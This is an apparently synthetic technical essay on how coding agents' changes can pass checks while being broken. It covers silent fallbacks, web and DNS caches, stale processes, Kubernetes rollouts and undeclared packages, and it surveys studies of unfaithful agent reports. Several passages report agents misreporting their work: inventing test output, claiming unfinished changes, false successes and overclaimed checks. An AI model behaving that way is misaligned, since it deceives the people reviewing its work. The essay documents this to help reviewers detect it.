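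The hypothesis is unproven but still plausible after these results, because training could set a default that instructions then override. The results do show that pressure from the prompt and the lack of any acceptable way to give up can matter as much as training. Parris proposes a more direct test, comparing a base model with the same model after training on human feedback, but leaves it for future work.

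For someone giving work to an agent, the experiments matter more than the theory. OpenAI's recommended prompt for Codex forbids broad error handlers and "success-shaped fallbacks", and the LessWrong post recommends similar wording. A commenter on the post says it also helps to ask the agent to review its changes afterwards and replace placeholder values with descriptive errors, because models can often find violations of the instructions that they couldn't avoid in the first draft. Based on Matter's runs, it may also help to add a sentence telling the agent what to do when it can't finish, and to give it a tool for doing so. Even then, 16 clean runs on a few small projects are too few to justify skipping the review.

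### Reading a change for fallbacks

A reviewer can start with a plain text search of everything the agent added or altered.

| What the agent may have added | What to search for |
|---|---|
| An error caught and dropped | `except`, `catch`, empty handlers, `2>/dev/null` in shell scripts |
| A default value | `.get()` or `getattr()` with a second choice, `or`, `??`, a bare number or string in a `return` |
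| Placeholder data | "mock", "sample", "dummy", "placeholder", "TODO", keys that look made up |
| A simpler substitute | "fallback", "basic", "simple", "legacy", an `import` inside a `try` block |
| A stand-in for a missing package | New files named after a dependency, changed expected values in tests |

The search will turn up plenty of harmless code and miss any fallback that uses none of these words. A reviewer should also look at the code that calls the functions the agent changed, because in the batch edit that Wu describes, the guard that hid the missing import was in the code surrounding the agent's lines.

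AIRA's scanner can do some of this automatically, but it produces a long list. On six business systems written with AI help, it reported 4,120 findings in 1,643 files, and Parris warns that not every finding is a defect. A language model may miss a lot if it does the search instead. Parris gave three files to a model called MiniMax M2, which passed them on 17 of the 22 checks that the scanner had marked as failed. This tiny test covered only one model and assumed the scanner was right each time, but it is a reason to run the mechanical search first and use a model to help sort the results.

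For each fallback, the reviewer then needs answers to four questions:

1. What triggers it?
2. What does it return?
3. Who finds out that it ran?
4. Can the caller, meaning the code that uses the result, tell the difference?

Suppose an agent had written the web shop's exchange-rate function like this, in Python:

```python
def usd_rate():
    try:
        rate = cache.get("EUR-USD")
        if rate is None:
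            rate = fetch_live_rate()
            cache.set("EUR-USD", rate, hours=24)
        return rate
    except Exception:
        return 1.20
```

Any error triggers the fallback, including a failure of the rate service, a misspelt function name or a problem with the cache. If the live call succeeds and only storing the result fails, the function throws away the correct rate, 1.08, and returns 1.20. Nobody finds out, because the handler logs nothing and the return value is a number like any other rate, so the page displays the price as usual.

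Reviewers get the trigger wrong more easily than the other answers, because the agent's comment or summary will probably mention only an outage of the rate service. An outage is a good reason to have a fallback, but it doesn't justify one that also catches errors caused by spelling mistakes.

Here is the same code without the constant:

```python
def usd_rate():
    rate = cache.get("EUR-USD")
    if rate is None:
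        rate = fetch_live_rate()  # raises RateServiceError on failure
        cache.set("EUR-USD", rate, hours=24)
    return rate

def price_label(euros):
    try:
        return f"${euros * usd_rate():.2f}"
    except RateServiceError:
        log.error("No exchange rate, showing euros")
        return f"€{euros:.2f}"
```

The page now shows the price in euros if the rate service fails. This is still a fallback, but its trigger is narrow, the log records it, and an American customer can see that something is different. A misspelt function name now breaks the page once the cache is empty. Until then the page still looks fine, so the reviewer has to deal with the cache separately.

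*Evolving Programmatic Skill Networks* (2026) includes an edit that removed a fallback from a program that plays Minecraft. A skill for collecting flint used the standard digging function if it was available and otherwise tried a cruder method, which hid the reason for the failure. The revised skill stops and reports an error if the standard function is missing.

### Amazon's case against fallback

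If a fallback is removed, the service will sometimes fail where it might have carried on. Jacob Gabrielson, a senior engineer at Amazon, argues that accepting these failures is usually better than keeping the fallback, and explains why Amazon almost never uses fallback in its own services. Gabrielson distinguishes fallback from a retry, which tries the same thing again, and from failover, which uses another copy of the same service.

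The main objection to fallback code is that it rarely runs. It may not run for years, and by then its authors will have forgotten how it works. It is also hard to test, because a real failure seldom happens in isolation. A test can simulate a program's failed request for memory, but on a real machine the rest of the system would be running out of memory at the same time. A fallback is also normally worse than the primary path in some way, or engineers would use it all the time, so it adds a second problem when the first one appears.

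Gabrielson's example is an outage of Amazon's shopping site in about 2001. The company had begun to show shipping speeds next to products. The speeds were in a supply-chain database that could not keep up with the website's traffic, so Amazon gave each web server a cache. If a server's cache failed, the server queried the database directly. This worked for months. Then all the caches failed at about the same time, every server queried the database, and the database locked up. The whole website went down, and so did Amazon's warehouses worldwide, which depended on the same database.

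Without the fallback, customers would have seen pages with no shipping speeds. An ordinary test would not have found the danger, because the database could easily handle the queries from one server with a broken cache.

Amazon prefers several alternatives:

- Engineers can spend the effort on making the primary path more reliable.
- A service can return an error and leave the caller to try again.
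- A system can send data out before anyone needs it. Amazon distributes login credentials to its cloud machines in advance, and they stay valid for many hours, so a short break in the distribution does no harm.
- Engineers can run both paths all the time and use answers from each, which turns the fallback into failover and exposes a broken path early.

In the shop, sending data in advance would mean a scheduled job that fetches the exchange rate every hour and stores it, so that no product page waits for the rate service. But if an agent broke the job, the page would keep using the last stored rate, so the shop would need its own rule for refusing an old one. Amazon's credentials don't depend on such a rule because they expire and stop working, so a long break in their distribution can't stay hidden.

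### What a fallback is worth

The argument for keeping a fallback is that it lets a system keep working when part of it fails. *LDP* (Prakash, 2026) describes a protocol for messages between AI agents. If a message format fails, the sender switches to a simpler one, and finally to plain text. In a simulation of 40 communication failures of four kinds, agents with this fallback completed every task, with an average quality loss of 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. Agents using a protocol without it completed 35% of tasks.

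Prakash says that this is not a reliability benchmark. The simulation followed fixed rules, and its results come directly from which features each protocol has. It did not model the fallback itself breaking, which is what Amazon worries about. The gap between 35% and 100% therefore shows how much a fallback is worth if it always works.

Suppose the primary path works 99% of the time and the fallback works 90% of the time. If the two fail independently, the service produces a result 99.9% of the time, and the failure rate drops from 1% to 0.1%. If whatever stops the primary path often stops the fallback too, so that the fallback works only half the time it is needed, the service produces a result 99.5% of the time. That is still better than having no fallback, unless the fallback does damage elsewhere, as one did at Amazon.

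If an agent breaks the primary path completely, the service still returns a result 90% of the time, and anyone checking a few pages by hand will probably conclude that it works. The availability calculation counts those results as successes, so it omits the drawback that matters most to someone verifying an agent's work, which is that the fallback hides the failure.

Whether to keep a fallback depends largely on how useful its result is to the person who receives it. The journal's stock sentence is useless to a user who wanted a summary of that day's entry, and an error message would be better. The alphabetical grouping defeats the purpose of a prototype. But a dollar price based on yesterday's exchange rate is good enough for most shoppers and much better than a blank page. The fixed rate of 1.20 was perhaps good enough once, but it gets less accurate as the market moves, and nobody has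 a reason to update it.

The reviewer should also check what the fallback depends on. A constant has no dependencies and adds no load, so it could not cause a disaster like the one in 2001, though a misspelt constant can still go unnoticed for months. A fallback that queries a shared database or a second provider can use up resources that other parts of the system need, as happened in Wu's system when the daytime jobs exhausted the free quota.

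When people build a fallback on purpose, somebody has usually thought about which failure it covers and what drawbacks it may have. When an agent adds a fallback that nobody requested, this thinking may not have happened. If nobody on the team can name the failure it covers, the team should remove it. The team also has to check that the fallbacks it keeps still work, by switching off the primary path from time to time.

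### Making the remaining fallbacks visible

If the shop decides to keep selling in dollars during an outage, it can use the last rate it received from the service:

```python
def usd_rate():
    saved = load_last_rate()  # value and time of the last live rate
    if saved and age(saved) < timedelta(hours=24):
        return Rate(saved.value, source="cache", as_of=saved.time)
    try:
        value = fetch_live_rate()
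    except RateServiceError:
        count("usd_rate.live_call_failed")
        if saved and age(saved) < timedelta(hours=72):
            return Rate(saved.value, source="old rate", as_of=saved.time)
        raise
    save_last_rate(value)
    return Rate(value, source="live", as_of=now())
```

The function returns each rate with its source and date. The page can show customers the date, and a reviewer can see which path produced a price. An agent checking its own work can look for "live" in the result as well as a plausible price. If the result is marked "cache", the agent can tell that it has not yet tested the live call.

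LDP similarly attaches a record to each result, naming the message format in use. Prakash also found a risk in such labels. In a test with 15 tasks, a model combined answers from three others, one of which was falsely labeled as verified, with 99% confidence. The combined answers scored 6.85 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.85 without labels. The test is small, but Wu's weekly review had a similar problem, because its status file always named a language model as the source. The code on each path has to write its own label, as the three `return` lines do here.

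The counter records each time the live call fails, so nobody has to notice the marks one by one. A reviewer can also compare the count before and after an agent's edit. If the live call failed twice last week and 400 times since this morning, the edit is the first place to look. How high the count may go before an alarm sounds depends on the traffic.

The age limit stops the fallback from hiding a fault indefinitely. After 72 hours the function raises the error again, the page shows prices in euros, and someone will probably complain. How wrong a price may be is a business decision, so an agent shouldn't choose the limit. A job that handles many items at once can instead limit the proportion that use the fallback. For example, if it converts 10,000 prices and more than 1% of them needed an old rate, it can stop with an error rather than publish the list.

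This version retries the live call on every page view while the rate service is down and the saved rate is more than a day old. The retries slow the page and add load to a service that is already failing. Waiting a minute between attempts would fix that, but it would add a few more lines of code to test. Amazon's engineers have a point about this growing complexity.

Anyone who tests or benchmarks a system with fallbacks should report how much of the result came from them. *SEVerA* (Banerjee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides a good example. Its system writes programs that call language models, and it guarantees that every output obeys a formal rule. Each call gets up to five attempts. If none of them obeys the rule, a fallback supplies an output that provably does. The fallback might replace a number outside the permitted range with the nearest permitted number. If the task is to add notes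 to a program to help a proof checker, the fallback returns the program unchanged.

A fallback like that is always safe and often useless, so a high score could mean little. Banerjee and colleagues therefore report how often the fallback supplied the final output, what it would score on its own, and how far the system beats its best rival with and without those cases:

| Benchmark | Fallback supplied the output | Fallback's score alone | Lead over best rival | Lead without fallback cases |
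|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program proofs (HumanEvalDafny) | 5.1% | 5.1% | 10.1 points | 8.1 points |
| Program proofs (DafnyBench) | 7.9% | 29.3% | 7.5 points | 5.9 points |
| Customer service, retail | 15.6% | 5.2% | 11.4 points | 10.6 points |
| Customer service, airline | 21.6% | 5.4% | 13.2 points | 9.7 points |
| Maths word problems | 2.1% | 0.0% | 21.3 points | 21.3 points |

Most of the lead remains without the fallback, so the fallback does not explain the system's success. On the airline tasks, though, it supplied more than a fifth of the outputs, and the lead shrinks by about a quarter without them. On DafnyBench, returning the program unchanged scores 29.3%, because some of the programs pass the proof checker as they are.

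Final scores alone can mislead when systems use a fallback at different rates, because they combine the agent's results with the fallback's. *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) tested whether written guidance about a project helps an agent repair it. When the agent ran out of steps, a fallback wrote a repair in a single attempt. This happened in 14.8% of cases with the new guidance, 30.8% with an older kind and 25.6% with none.

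Banerjee and colleagues suggest that a future version of their system could raise an error for the surrounding program to handle, instead of using the fallback. Training would then aim to make those errors rare. Raising an error is close to Amazon's advice to leave the failure to the caller. It would also make the separate count unnecessary, because every case the model couldn't handle would show up as an error.

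## Getting past caches, old processes and leftover packages

An agent can write code without fallbacks and still get a misleading result when it checks its work, because the check may use something older than the change. The browser may show a cached page. A server that started last week may still have its old settings in memory. The program may be using a package installed for another project.

Many of these copies eventually expire, so unlike with a fallback, repeating a check the next day can reveal the fault. But the fault then appears at a time unrelated to the edit. To find it sooner, a reviewer needs to know what sign each kind of copy leaves.

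### Web and application caches

A web cache stores copies of pages between the visitor and the origin server, the machine that produces the pages. Browsers have one, and large sites often use others around the world. The origin can send each page with a header, a line of extra information specifying how many seconds a copy stays fresh. During that time, a cache can answer without contacting the origin. If the origin sets no limit, the cache may estimate one. According to the RFC Editor's *HTTP Caching*, the current standard, a typical estimate is 10% of the time since the page last changed, so a page unedited for 100 days could count as fresh for another ten.

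Even an expired copy can hide a broken origin. *HTTP Cache-Control Extensions for Stale Content* (Nottingham, 2010) defines `stale-if-error`, a rule that lets a cache use an expired copy if the origin returns a server error or can't be reached. In the paper's example, a copy is fresh for 600 seconds and the rule allows 1,200 more. If an agent breaks the origin just after a cache has stored the page, the cache doesn't need to contact the origin for the first ten minutes. For the next twenty, it contacts the origin, receives status 500 (a server error), and sends visitors the old page with status 200 (success). Visitors see the error only after half an hour.

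Nottingham's other rule, `stale-while-revalidate`, makes pages load faster by letting the cache send the expired copy at once and fetch a new one in the background. The first visitor after the expiry therefore gets the old page even when everything works. A single reload at that moment can hide a successful repair or a newly broken page.

The `Age` header is the simplest sign of a cached answer. It gives the estimated number of seconds since the origin produced or confirmed the page. If the header is present, the origin did neither for this request. In Nottingham's example, the page that hides the error arrives with an `Age` of 900. But a missing `Age` header doesn't prove that the request reached the origin.

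Nottingham's *The Cache-Status HTTP Response Header Field* defines a newer header that lists the caches that handled the request, starting with the one nearest the origin. `hit` means a cache answered by itself, and `fwd` means it passed the request on. An entry such as `hit; ttl=-412` marks a copy that expired 412 seconds ago. The header is optional, and some sites leave it out because it can help attackers.

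A browser or test script can ask for a fresh page by putting `no-cache` in its request, but the standard lets a cache ignore this. Sending the request straight to the origin server is safer. If that isn't possible, adding a made-up parameter to the page's address usually works, because the cache has no copy under the new address. Some caches ignore such parameters, so the reviewer should still check the headers. The browser's Back button doesn't help, since it may show an earlier page that has expired.

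The origin can also forbid caches from serving expired copies by sending `must-revalidate` with the page. If a copy has expired and the cache can't reach the origin, the cache must then return an error. The RFC Editor's standard reserves this for cases where an old answer could do harm, such as a payment that silently never happens.

The web shop stores its exchange rate in an application cache behind the origin server, so a page generated a second ago can still contain yesterday's rate. None of these headers will show that. The reviewer has to delete the stored rate before loading the page, unless the code labels each rate with its source and date.

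### Name servers

Before a browser can contact a site, it has to turn the site's name into a numerical address. It asks a resolver, usually run by the internet provider, which gets the address from the site's authoritative name server and keeps it for a set time.

If an agent breaks the authoritative server, resolvers may go on giving out the old address after it expires. *Serving Stale Data to Improve DNS Resiliency* (Lawrence, Kumari and Sood, 2020) sets out how this should work. A resolver first tries to refresh the address. If the authoritative server doesn't respond or returns an error, the resolver can use the expired address for a suggested maximum of one to three days past the expiry. During that time, the site keeps working only for visitors whose resolver has a copy of the address.

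The answer isn't marked as old. The resolver gives the expired address a new lifetime, with 30 seconds recommended, so it looks like any other short-lived record. The engineers who discussed the standard considered adding a flag for such answers but decided it wasn't worth the trouble. A reviewer who looks up the name in the usual way therefore can't tell whether the authoritative server works, and has to query that server directly, which takes a few seconds. Lawrence and colleagues mention a similar precaution for certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for a website's identity. These authorities would look up each name from the root of the naming system or use a resolver that doesn't serve expired data.

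Deleting a DNS name is easier to notice than breaking the authoritative server. After a deletion, the server replies that the name doesn't exist, and resolvers accept this as a valid answer as soon as their cached copy expires.

The old answer may not be the most recent one that worked. Lawrence and colleagues describe an early version of this feature in BIND, a widely used name-server program. A site had replaced its address with an alias for another name, but BIND kept both records. When both had expired and the authoritative servers were unavailable, BIND returned the older address.

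### Processes and logins from before the change

Many programs read their configuration file only when they start. If an agent edits the file and reloads the page, the page still comes from a process using the old version. A missing bracket in the file may do no harm until the machine restarts for a security update weeks later, and people will then probably blame the update.

A process that started before the last change to its configuration file may still be using the old version. On Linux, `ps` shows when a process started. Some programs can also check a configuration file without loading it. This is quicker than a restart, but it finds only mistakes in the file's form, so it misses a valid address for the wrong database.

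Saved credentials hide mistakes in the same way. A program often logs in to another service once, receives a token valid for some hours, and attaches it to every request. If an agent misspells the name of the setting that holds the password, requests will still succeed until the token expires. If the token was issued before the edit, probably nobody has tested the new login. The reviewer can test it by discarding the token on a test copy of the system and running the program again.

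An agent often works under a developer's account, which can read files and databases that the service's own account can't. Waiting for a token to expire won't reveal a permission the service lacks, so someone has to run the program under the service's account. The backup job in Wu's system failed because of this kind of missing permission.

### Rolling updates

Large services run several copies of a program at once and replace them gradually, so that updates don't interrupt users. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs on groups of machines, does this by default. It runs each copy in a unit called a Pod, and a Deployment specifies how many Pods there should be and which version they run.

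*Deployments*, a page of the official Kubernetes documentation, describes an update that gets stuck. Three Pods are running the web server nginx. Someone mistypes the new version, 1.16.1, as 1.161, and the command prints a message that the Deployment has been updated. Kubernetes creates one new Pod, which repeatedly fails to download the nonexistent version. Since Kubernetes removes old Pods only when enough new ones are ready, the three old ones keep serving visitors, and the Deployment's status still shows `Available: True`. A new version that crashes on startup would leave the service in much the same state.

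By default, Kubernetes lets up to a quarter of the Pods be missing during an update, rounded down to a whole number. A quarter of three is 0.75, which rounds down to zero, so all three old Pods stay. With eight Pods, Kubernetes could remove two old ones and leave six to do the work of eight.

Three commands expose the problem:

- `kubectl get deployments` has a column headed UP-TO-DATE, which counts the Pods on the new version. Here it would show 1 instead of 3.
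- `kubectl get rs` lists the old and new groups of Pods separately, with three ready in the old group and none in the new.
- `kubectl rollout status` waits for the update to finish. It returns an error if the update makes no progress before a deadline, which is 600 seconds by default.

An agent that stops waiting after a minute has therefore confirmed only that the update hadn't finished by then. Kubernetes reports a stalled update but takes no other action, so the old version can keep serving visitors indefinitely. The fault may begin to matter when traffic grows. If an autoscaler requests more Pods during an update, Kubernetes divides them between the two versions. In one of the documentation's examples, three of five extra Pods go to the old version and two go to the new one, where they are useless if the new version can't start.

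Sometimes no update starts. Kubernetes replaces Pods only when someone changes the Deployment's Pod template, the part that describes what each Pod runs. If an agent changes settings stored elsewhere, the old Pods stay, and a program that reads its settings only at startup will keep using the old settings. A paused Deployment also accepts a new version without rolling it out, and the deadline doesn't apply while it is paused.

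A successful result from `kubectl rollout status` isn't conclusive either. By default, a new Pod counts as available as soon as it is ready, so a Pod that crashes a minute later may already have replaced an old one. The `minReadySeconds` setting makes Kubernetes wait longer before counting a new Pod as available.

Kubernetes' *Update a Deployment Without Downtime* describes another update strategy, Recreate, which stops every old Pod before starting any new ones. No old Pod is left to hide a broken version, but the service is down in the meantime. The downtime is usually acceptable on a test system but rarely on a live one, since `kubectl get rs` gives the same information without it.

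### Build caches and leftover packages

A build tool turns source code into files that a computer can run, and often keeps those files so it can skip unchanged parts next time. Suppose the web shop loads its currency module by name when it starts, and an agent deletes the module's source file because nothing seems to use it. The compiled copy from an earlier build may still be in the output folder, so the shop starts normally, but it will fail for the next person who downloads and builds the project. Deleting the output folder and rebuilding would expose the mistake. Building from a fresh copy of the repository is better, because it also reveals any new file the agent forgot to commit.

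Third-party packages can be left over in the same way. A project lists the packages it needs in a manifest, and a package manager installs them from that list. If an agent installs a package by hand to get past an error and doesn't add it to the manifest, the program works on that machine but may fail elsewhere.

Vangala, Adibifar and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)*, tested how often agents' projects run on a clean machine. They gave the same 100 tasks to Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini, and every prompt asked for a complete list of dependencies. They ran each of the 300 projects on a cloud machine, adding only the packages that project listed, and reset the machine after each one. Ninety-five projects (31.7%) failed. The success rate was 89.2% for Python, 61.9% for JavaScript and 44.0% for Java.

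Most of these failures were unrelated to leftover packages. Only 10 of the 95 projects, about 3% of all 300, failed because a package was missing from the manifest. Fifty had bugs in the code, 16 were too malformed to process, and the other 19 had various problems, including packages that needed conflicting versions of each other. Vangala and colleagues do not report whether the failed projects had ever worked anywhere else. The study is therefore good evidence that a clean run finds many faults, but weak evidence about how often an agent's own environment had been hiding them.

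### Declared, installed and loaded packages

In a follow-up study that looks more closely at the packages, *Code That Works, Environments That Don't*, Vangala and Malik (2026) gave three agents 50 tasks in each of four languages, which produced 600 projects. They then had Claude Code repeat all its tasks twice more, bringing the total to 1,000. They ran each project in a new container, an isolated environment with little more than the tools for its language. If a project failed, they passed the error back to the agent, which had up to ten attempts to repair the project.

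For each project they compared three lists:

| List | What is on it | How they obtained it |
|---|---|---|
| Declared | Packages the agent named in its first manifest | Reading the manifest |
| Installed | Everything the package manager installed for the final version | Asking the package manager |
| Loaded | Packages the program used in one run | Recording which files the program opened |

The lists of declared and installed packages differ even when nothing is wrong. If a Python project declares only pandas, a data analysis package, the package manager also installs five others that pandas needs.

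Vangala and Malik name three kinds of mismatch. A phantom package is declared but never loaded, a hidden package is loaded but not declared, and bloat is installed but never loaded. JavaScript had the largest gaps. About 49% of its declared packages were phantoms, compared with about 5% in both Python and Java. About 62% of its loaded packages were hidden, and about 22% of its installed packages were bloat. On average, a JavaScript project ended up with 11.4 times as many packages as its first manifest declared, compared with 4.0 times for Java and 2.1 for Python.

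The 62% is less alarming than it sounds, because the package manager installs many hidden packages automatically when a declared package needs them. These packages matter for security checks because they run without appearing in the manifest, but they won't make the program fail on another machine. A leftover package is one that the program loads but that no declared package brings with it. The study gives no overall rate for leftover packages.

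C++ has no standard package manager, and programs often rely on libraries that belong to the operating system. Claude Code's C++ projects failed on the first attempt in 32 of 50 tasks, 28 of them because the container lacked a system library. Many developers' machines have these libraries, so the same projects might well have passed there. Missing system libraries also caused 5 of Codex's 28 failures, but none of Gemini's 10. The agents repaired all of these projects once they saw the error message.

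Repair generally worked well. Claude Code's first-attempt success rate ranged from 18% in Java to 96% in JavaScript, and it rose to 100% in all four languages after repair. The other two agents finished at 94% or higher in every language. So agents can fix most of these faults if somebody runs a test in a clean environment and shows them the error.

Success rates differed widely between the two studies. Claude Code's Java projects ran 80% of the time in the first study and 18% on the first attempt in the second. For Gemini's Python projects, the rates were 100% and 32%. The tasks, prompts, machines and probably the models had changed, so neither set of figures is a safe guide to how an agent will do on someone else's project.

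A successful clean run also doesn't show that the next version an agent generates will work. In the three rounds of the same tasks, Claude Code never declared the same set of packages all three times. If an agent rewrites a project from the beginning, the project needs another clean test.

The method records one run, so it misses packages that the program loads only in unusual circumstances. It also can't detect C++ libraries that become part of the program when it is built, which makes the C++ figures for phantoms and bloat unreliable.

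### A user's report about Antigravity

The older copy may even be inside the agent's own tool, according to *Antigravity bug* (2026), a user's May 2026 post on Google's developer forum. The user was running the model Gemini 3 Flash in Antigravity, Google's coding tool. After a session of more than three hours, the tool displayed changes to seven files, two of them new, and the user clicked "Accept all". The agent reported that it had finished the work and that the tests passed, and it included the test output.

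The user then searched the whole disk from outside the tool and found neither of the new files. The project's history had no record of them, and the existing files lacked the changes the user looked for. When the user showed the agent this evidence, it said it had been working in a "shadow filesystem", a staged copy of the files that had never reached the disk. It also admitted inventing the test output.

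Google hasn't confirmed that explanation in the post, and a model that has just invented a test result can also invent a reason for it. The two accounts also conflict. The user says that none of the claimed changes existed, but the agent's account mentions an edit to one of the seven files that the user had found on the disk. If the staged copy was real, the agent's session used it as an alternative path and read from it instead of the disk. If the agent made up the results, there was no alternative path and the report was simply false. The user's checks would have exposed the problem in either case because they didn't rely on anything the agent's session displayed.

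### A procedure for a clean check

The steps below run roughly from cheap to expensive. The costs are rough estimates for a small or medium-sized project.

| Step | What to do | Cost | When less is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the version that answered | Compare the version in the response with the agent's last commit, and check the `Age` header, the process's start time or the UP-TO-DATE column | Seconds, plus perhaps an hour once to make the program report its version | Always worth doing |
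| 2. Force a fresh read | Ask the origin or the authoritative name server directly, or delete the one cache entry concerned | Seconds and one slow request | Skip it if there is no cache between the change and the result |
| 3. Restart | Stop the program, discard saved logins and start it again | A minute or so on a test copy, but possibly an interruption on a live system | Skip it if the process started and logged in after the edit |
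| 4. Rebuild from nothing | Download the repository into an empty container, install only the declared packages, then build and test | Several minutes of computer time, or hours for a very large project | A restart will do if the edit added or removed no files, packages or build settings |
| 5. Test from outside the agent's session | Use another terminal, and for important changes another account and machine | A minute for a terminal, and up to a day to set up a separate machine | For a small edit, look at the files on disk and run the program once yourself |

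The first step shows which code produced the response but not which data it used. In the web shop, the page could show the correct version and still contain a rate that the old code had fetched. The next step is therefore a fresh read, even when the version is correct.

Deleting one cache entry adds almost no load, but emptying a large shared cache on a live system can be dangerous because every request then goes to the servers behind it at once. This took Amazon's site down in about 2001. Restarting a live service is also risky, because a broken configuration will stop it. If the service is going to fail that way eventually, it is better for it to fail while someone is watching and has the old configuration file ready.

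Many teams already rebuild every change automatically on a separate machine. This covers the fourth step only if the machine starts empty, and such services often keep packages from earlier runs to save time. Switching off this reuse only once a week and for changes to the manifest limits the extra build time. A failed rebuild also takes up people's time. In the first study by Vangala and colleagues, each failed project took about 15 minutes to debug by hand, or about eight hours for every 100 projects generated. Handing the error back to the agent should take much less time, judging by the repairs in the second study.

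Rebuilding the web shop might not reveal the broken live call. If the exchange rates are stored on a separate cache server, the rebuilt shop will connect to it and still display $108. If the reviewer deletes the cached rate, the page will show $120 because the shop then uses the hard-coded rate. The reviewer has to disable the hard-coded rate as well to see the live call fail.

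## What the agent's own tests and report can show

If an agent breaks the shop's live call and then loads the product page successfully, it has run a test that passed. How much that result shows depends on what would have to happen inside the program for the test to fail.

### Three conditions for a failure

In *Improving the Software Development Process Using Testability Research*, Voas and Miller give three conditions that must hold, in order, before a fault causes a failure. The program has to run the faulty code, the code has to produce a wrong value in the program's internal state, and the wrong value has to reach the output. If any of these conditions isn't met, the output is correct and the test passes.

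The cache keeps the first condition from being met, because the shop doesn't make the live call while the cache holds a rate, however badly the agent has broken that call. A fallback keeps the third from being met. The live call runs and fails to get a rate, but the error handler supplies a substitute before the program builds the page.

The hard-coded rate of 1.20 does this imperfectly because it leads to a wrong price, but the test may still pass. Every test has an oracle, the means of deciding whether an outcome is right. If the agent checks only that the page shows a price, the test passes with the wrong price of $120 as well as with the correct price of $108.

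| The shop after the agent's edit | Faulty code runs | Wrong internal state | Wrong output | Test fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cache filled | no | no | no | no |
| Cache empty, hard-coded rate happens to be correct | yes | yes | no | no |
| Cache empty, hard-coded rate is 1.20, test accepts any price | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Cache empty, hard-coded rate is 1.20, test compares the price with the market | yes | yes | yes | yes |

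*PIE* (Voas, 1992), short for propagation, infection and execution, presents a way to estimate the probability of each condition by experiment. For execution, a tool adds a print command to a line of code and counts how many random inputs reach it. For infection, it alters the line slightly and counts how often the program's internal state changes. For propagation, it pauses the program just after the line, overwrites a variable with a random value, and checks whether the output changes when the program continues. If the output changes in 3 of 10 trials, the estimate is 0.3.

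The chance that one random test reveals a fault is the product of the three probabilities, provided the oracle can detect a wrong output. Suppose 2% of requests miss the cache and nothing else hides the fault. A single request has a 2% chance of revealing it. With 50 independent requests, the chance that at least one reveals it is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Reaching 95% takes 149 requests.

If a fallback returns an acceptable value nine times out of ten, the chance that a single request reveals the fault drops to 0.2%. Fifty requests then have about a 10% chance of revealing it, and reaching 95% takes about 1,500. If the fallback always returns a value that passes the test, no number of requests will reveal the fault.

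The 64% also holds only if the requests are independent. In the shop they aren't, because one cached exchange rate serves every page. If the first page uses the cached rate, the next 49 pages loaded in the same minute will almost certainly use it too, so the agent learns little more from 50 requests than from one. Deleting the cached rate before a single request is quicker and ensures that the live call runs.

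### Wrong values that disappear on the way

A program can also hide a wrong value by accident, without a cache or fallback. Software testers call it coincidental correctness when a program runs faulty code and still produces the right output. Failed error propagation is the narrower case where the faulty code produces a wrong internal value that disappears before reaching the output.

*An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs* (Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example. A function should add 2 to a number but multiplies it by 3 instead. The next line divides the result by 4 and keeps the remainder. For an input of 4, the correct remainder is 2 and the faulty code gives 0, so a test fails. For an input of 5, the correct code computes 7 and the faulty code computes 15, but both leave a remainder of 3, so a test passes.

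They then measured how often this happens with real bugs from open-source Java projects by running the faulty and repaired versions side by side and comparing their variables. The rate was practically zero when they tested single functions, using 386 bugs, but 11.4% when they ran a whole program, a compiler with 132 of those bugs. Earlier studies had reported rates from 7.4% to 78%, mostly for artificial faults.

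Agents often check their work by loading a page to see whether it works, which tests the whole program and is therefore the less reliable kind of test. But 11.4% is a poor estimate for a system with fallbacks. The study covered only bugs that programmers had found and repaired, so it left out any that stayed hidden. Also, the wrong values in the study disappeared by chance, whereas engineers design fallbacks to replace them.

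*Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark* (2018) points out that coincidental correctness makes a program look more reliable than it is, because an unrelated change can later expose the defect. Anthropic's "top-k" fault surfaced this way after engineers removed the workaround that had been masking it.

Jahangirova and colleagues recommend checking intermediate steps when testing a whole program. Voas and Miller advise programmers to let each part of a program return more of its internal state, even though programmers are usually told to keep such details private. The version of the shop's code that returns each exchange rate with its source does what Voas and Miller advise.

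### How often agents' reports are wrong

Most users learn the result of a self-check from the agent's report, and the report may be wrong even if the check was good.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared each claim in 435 reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents with the record of what the agent had done. In 162 of the reports (37%), at least one claim was false or went beyond the evidence. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them, 69% overstated how much the work had achieved. After a challenge, users needed an average of 4.3 more messages to sort out the problem.

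The 37% is not an estimate of how often reports conceal a masked fault. Some of the false claims did little harm, such as one agent's miscount of a project's to-do files. More importantly, the measure would usually miss a report like the one in the web shop, because an agent that writes "the page shows $108" is telling the truth and the record supports it.

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) instead compared agents' claims with the final state of the system, which can reveal a fault that the record doesn't show. The main data are 9,876 simulated customer service runs by eight families of models. The agent failed in 1,730 of them, for example because a refund it had promised was missing from the database. Advani calls a failure a "false success" when the agent says the task is done. False successes made up 45% of failures on airline tasks and 48% on retail tasks,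 but only 3% on telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also check the state of the system. The difference may have other causes, because telecom was the only domain where the customer could do this and it had just 15 false successes.

The percentages are shares of failed runs. Advani counted 616 false successes, about 6% of all runs. In another benchmark, where agents used simulated apps for shopping, music and payments, 76% of failures were false successes. That figure comes from much older models and covers only failed runs in which the agent recorded a verdict on its own work.

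These studies measure how often reports are wrong, but preventing wrong reports requires knowing why they are wrong. The agent may not have looked for the fault, in which case an instruction to look may be enough. Its check may have gone through a path that hid the fault, and that check will keep passing until somebody changes it. Or the agent may have seen the fault and not reported it. The evidence is then already in its transcript, where another person or program can find it.

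### When the agent did not look

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested whether agents do the checking they report. They gave 12 models five file-review tasks, such as auditing the security of a billing service, and recorded which files each agent opened across 1,140 runs. Every set of files was small enough to read in full, and nothing prevented the agents from doing so.

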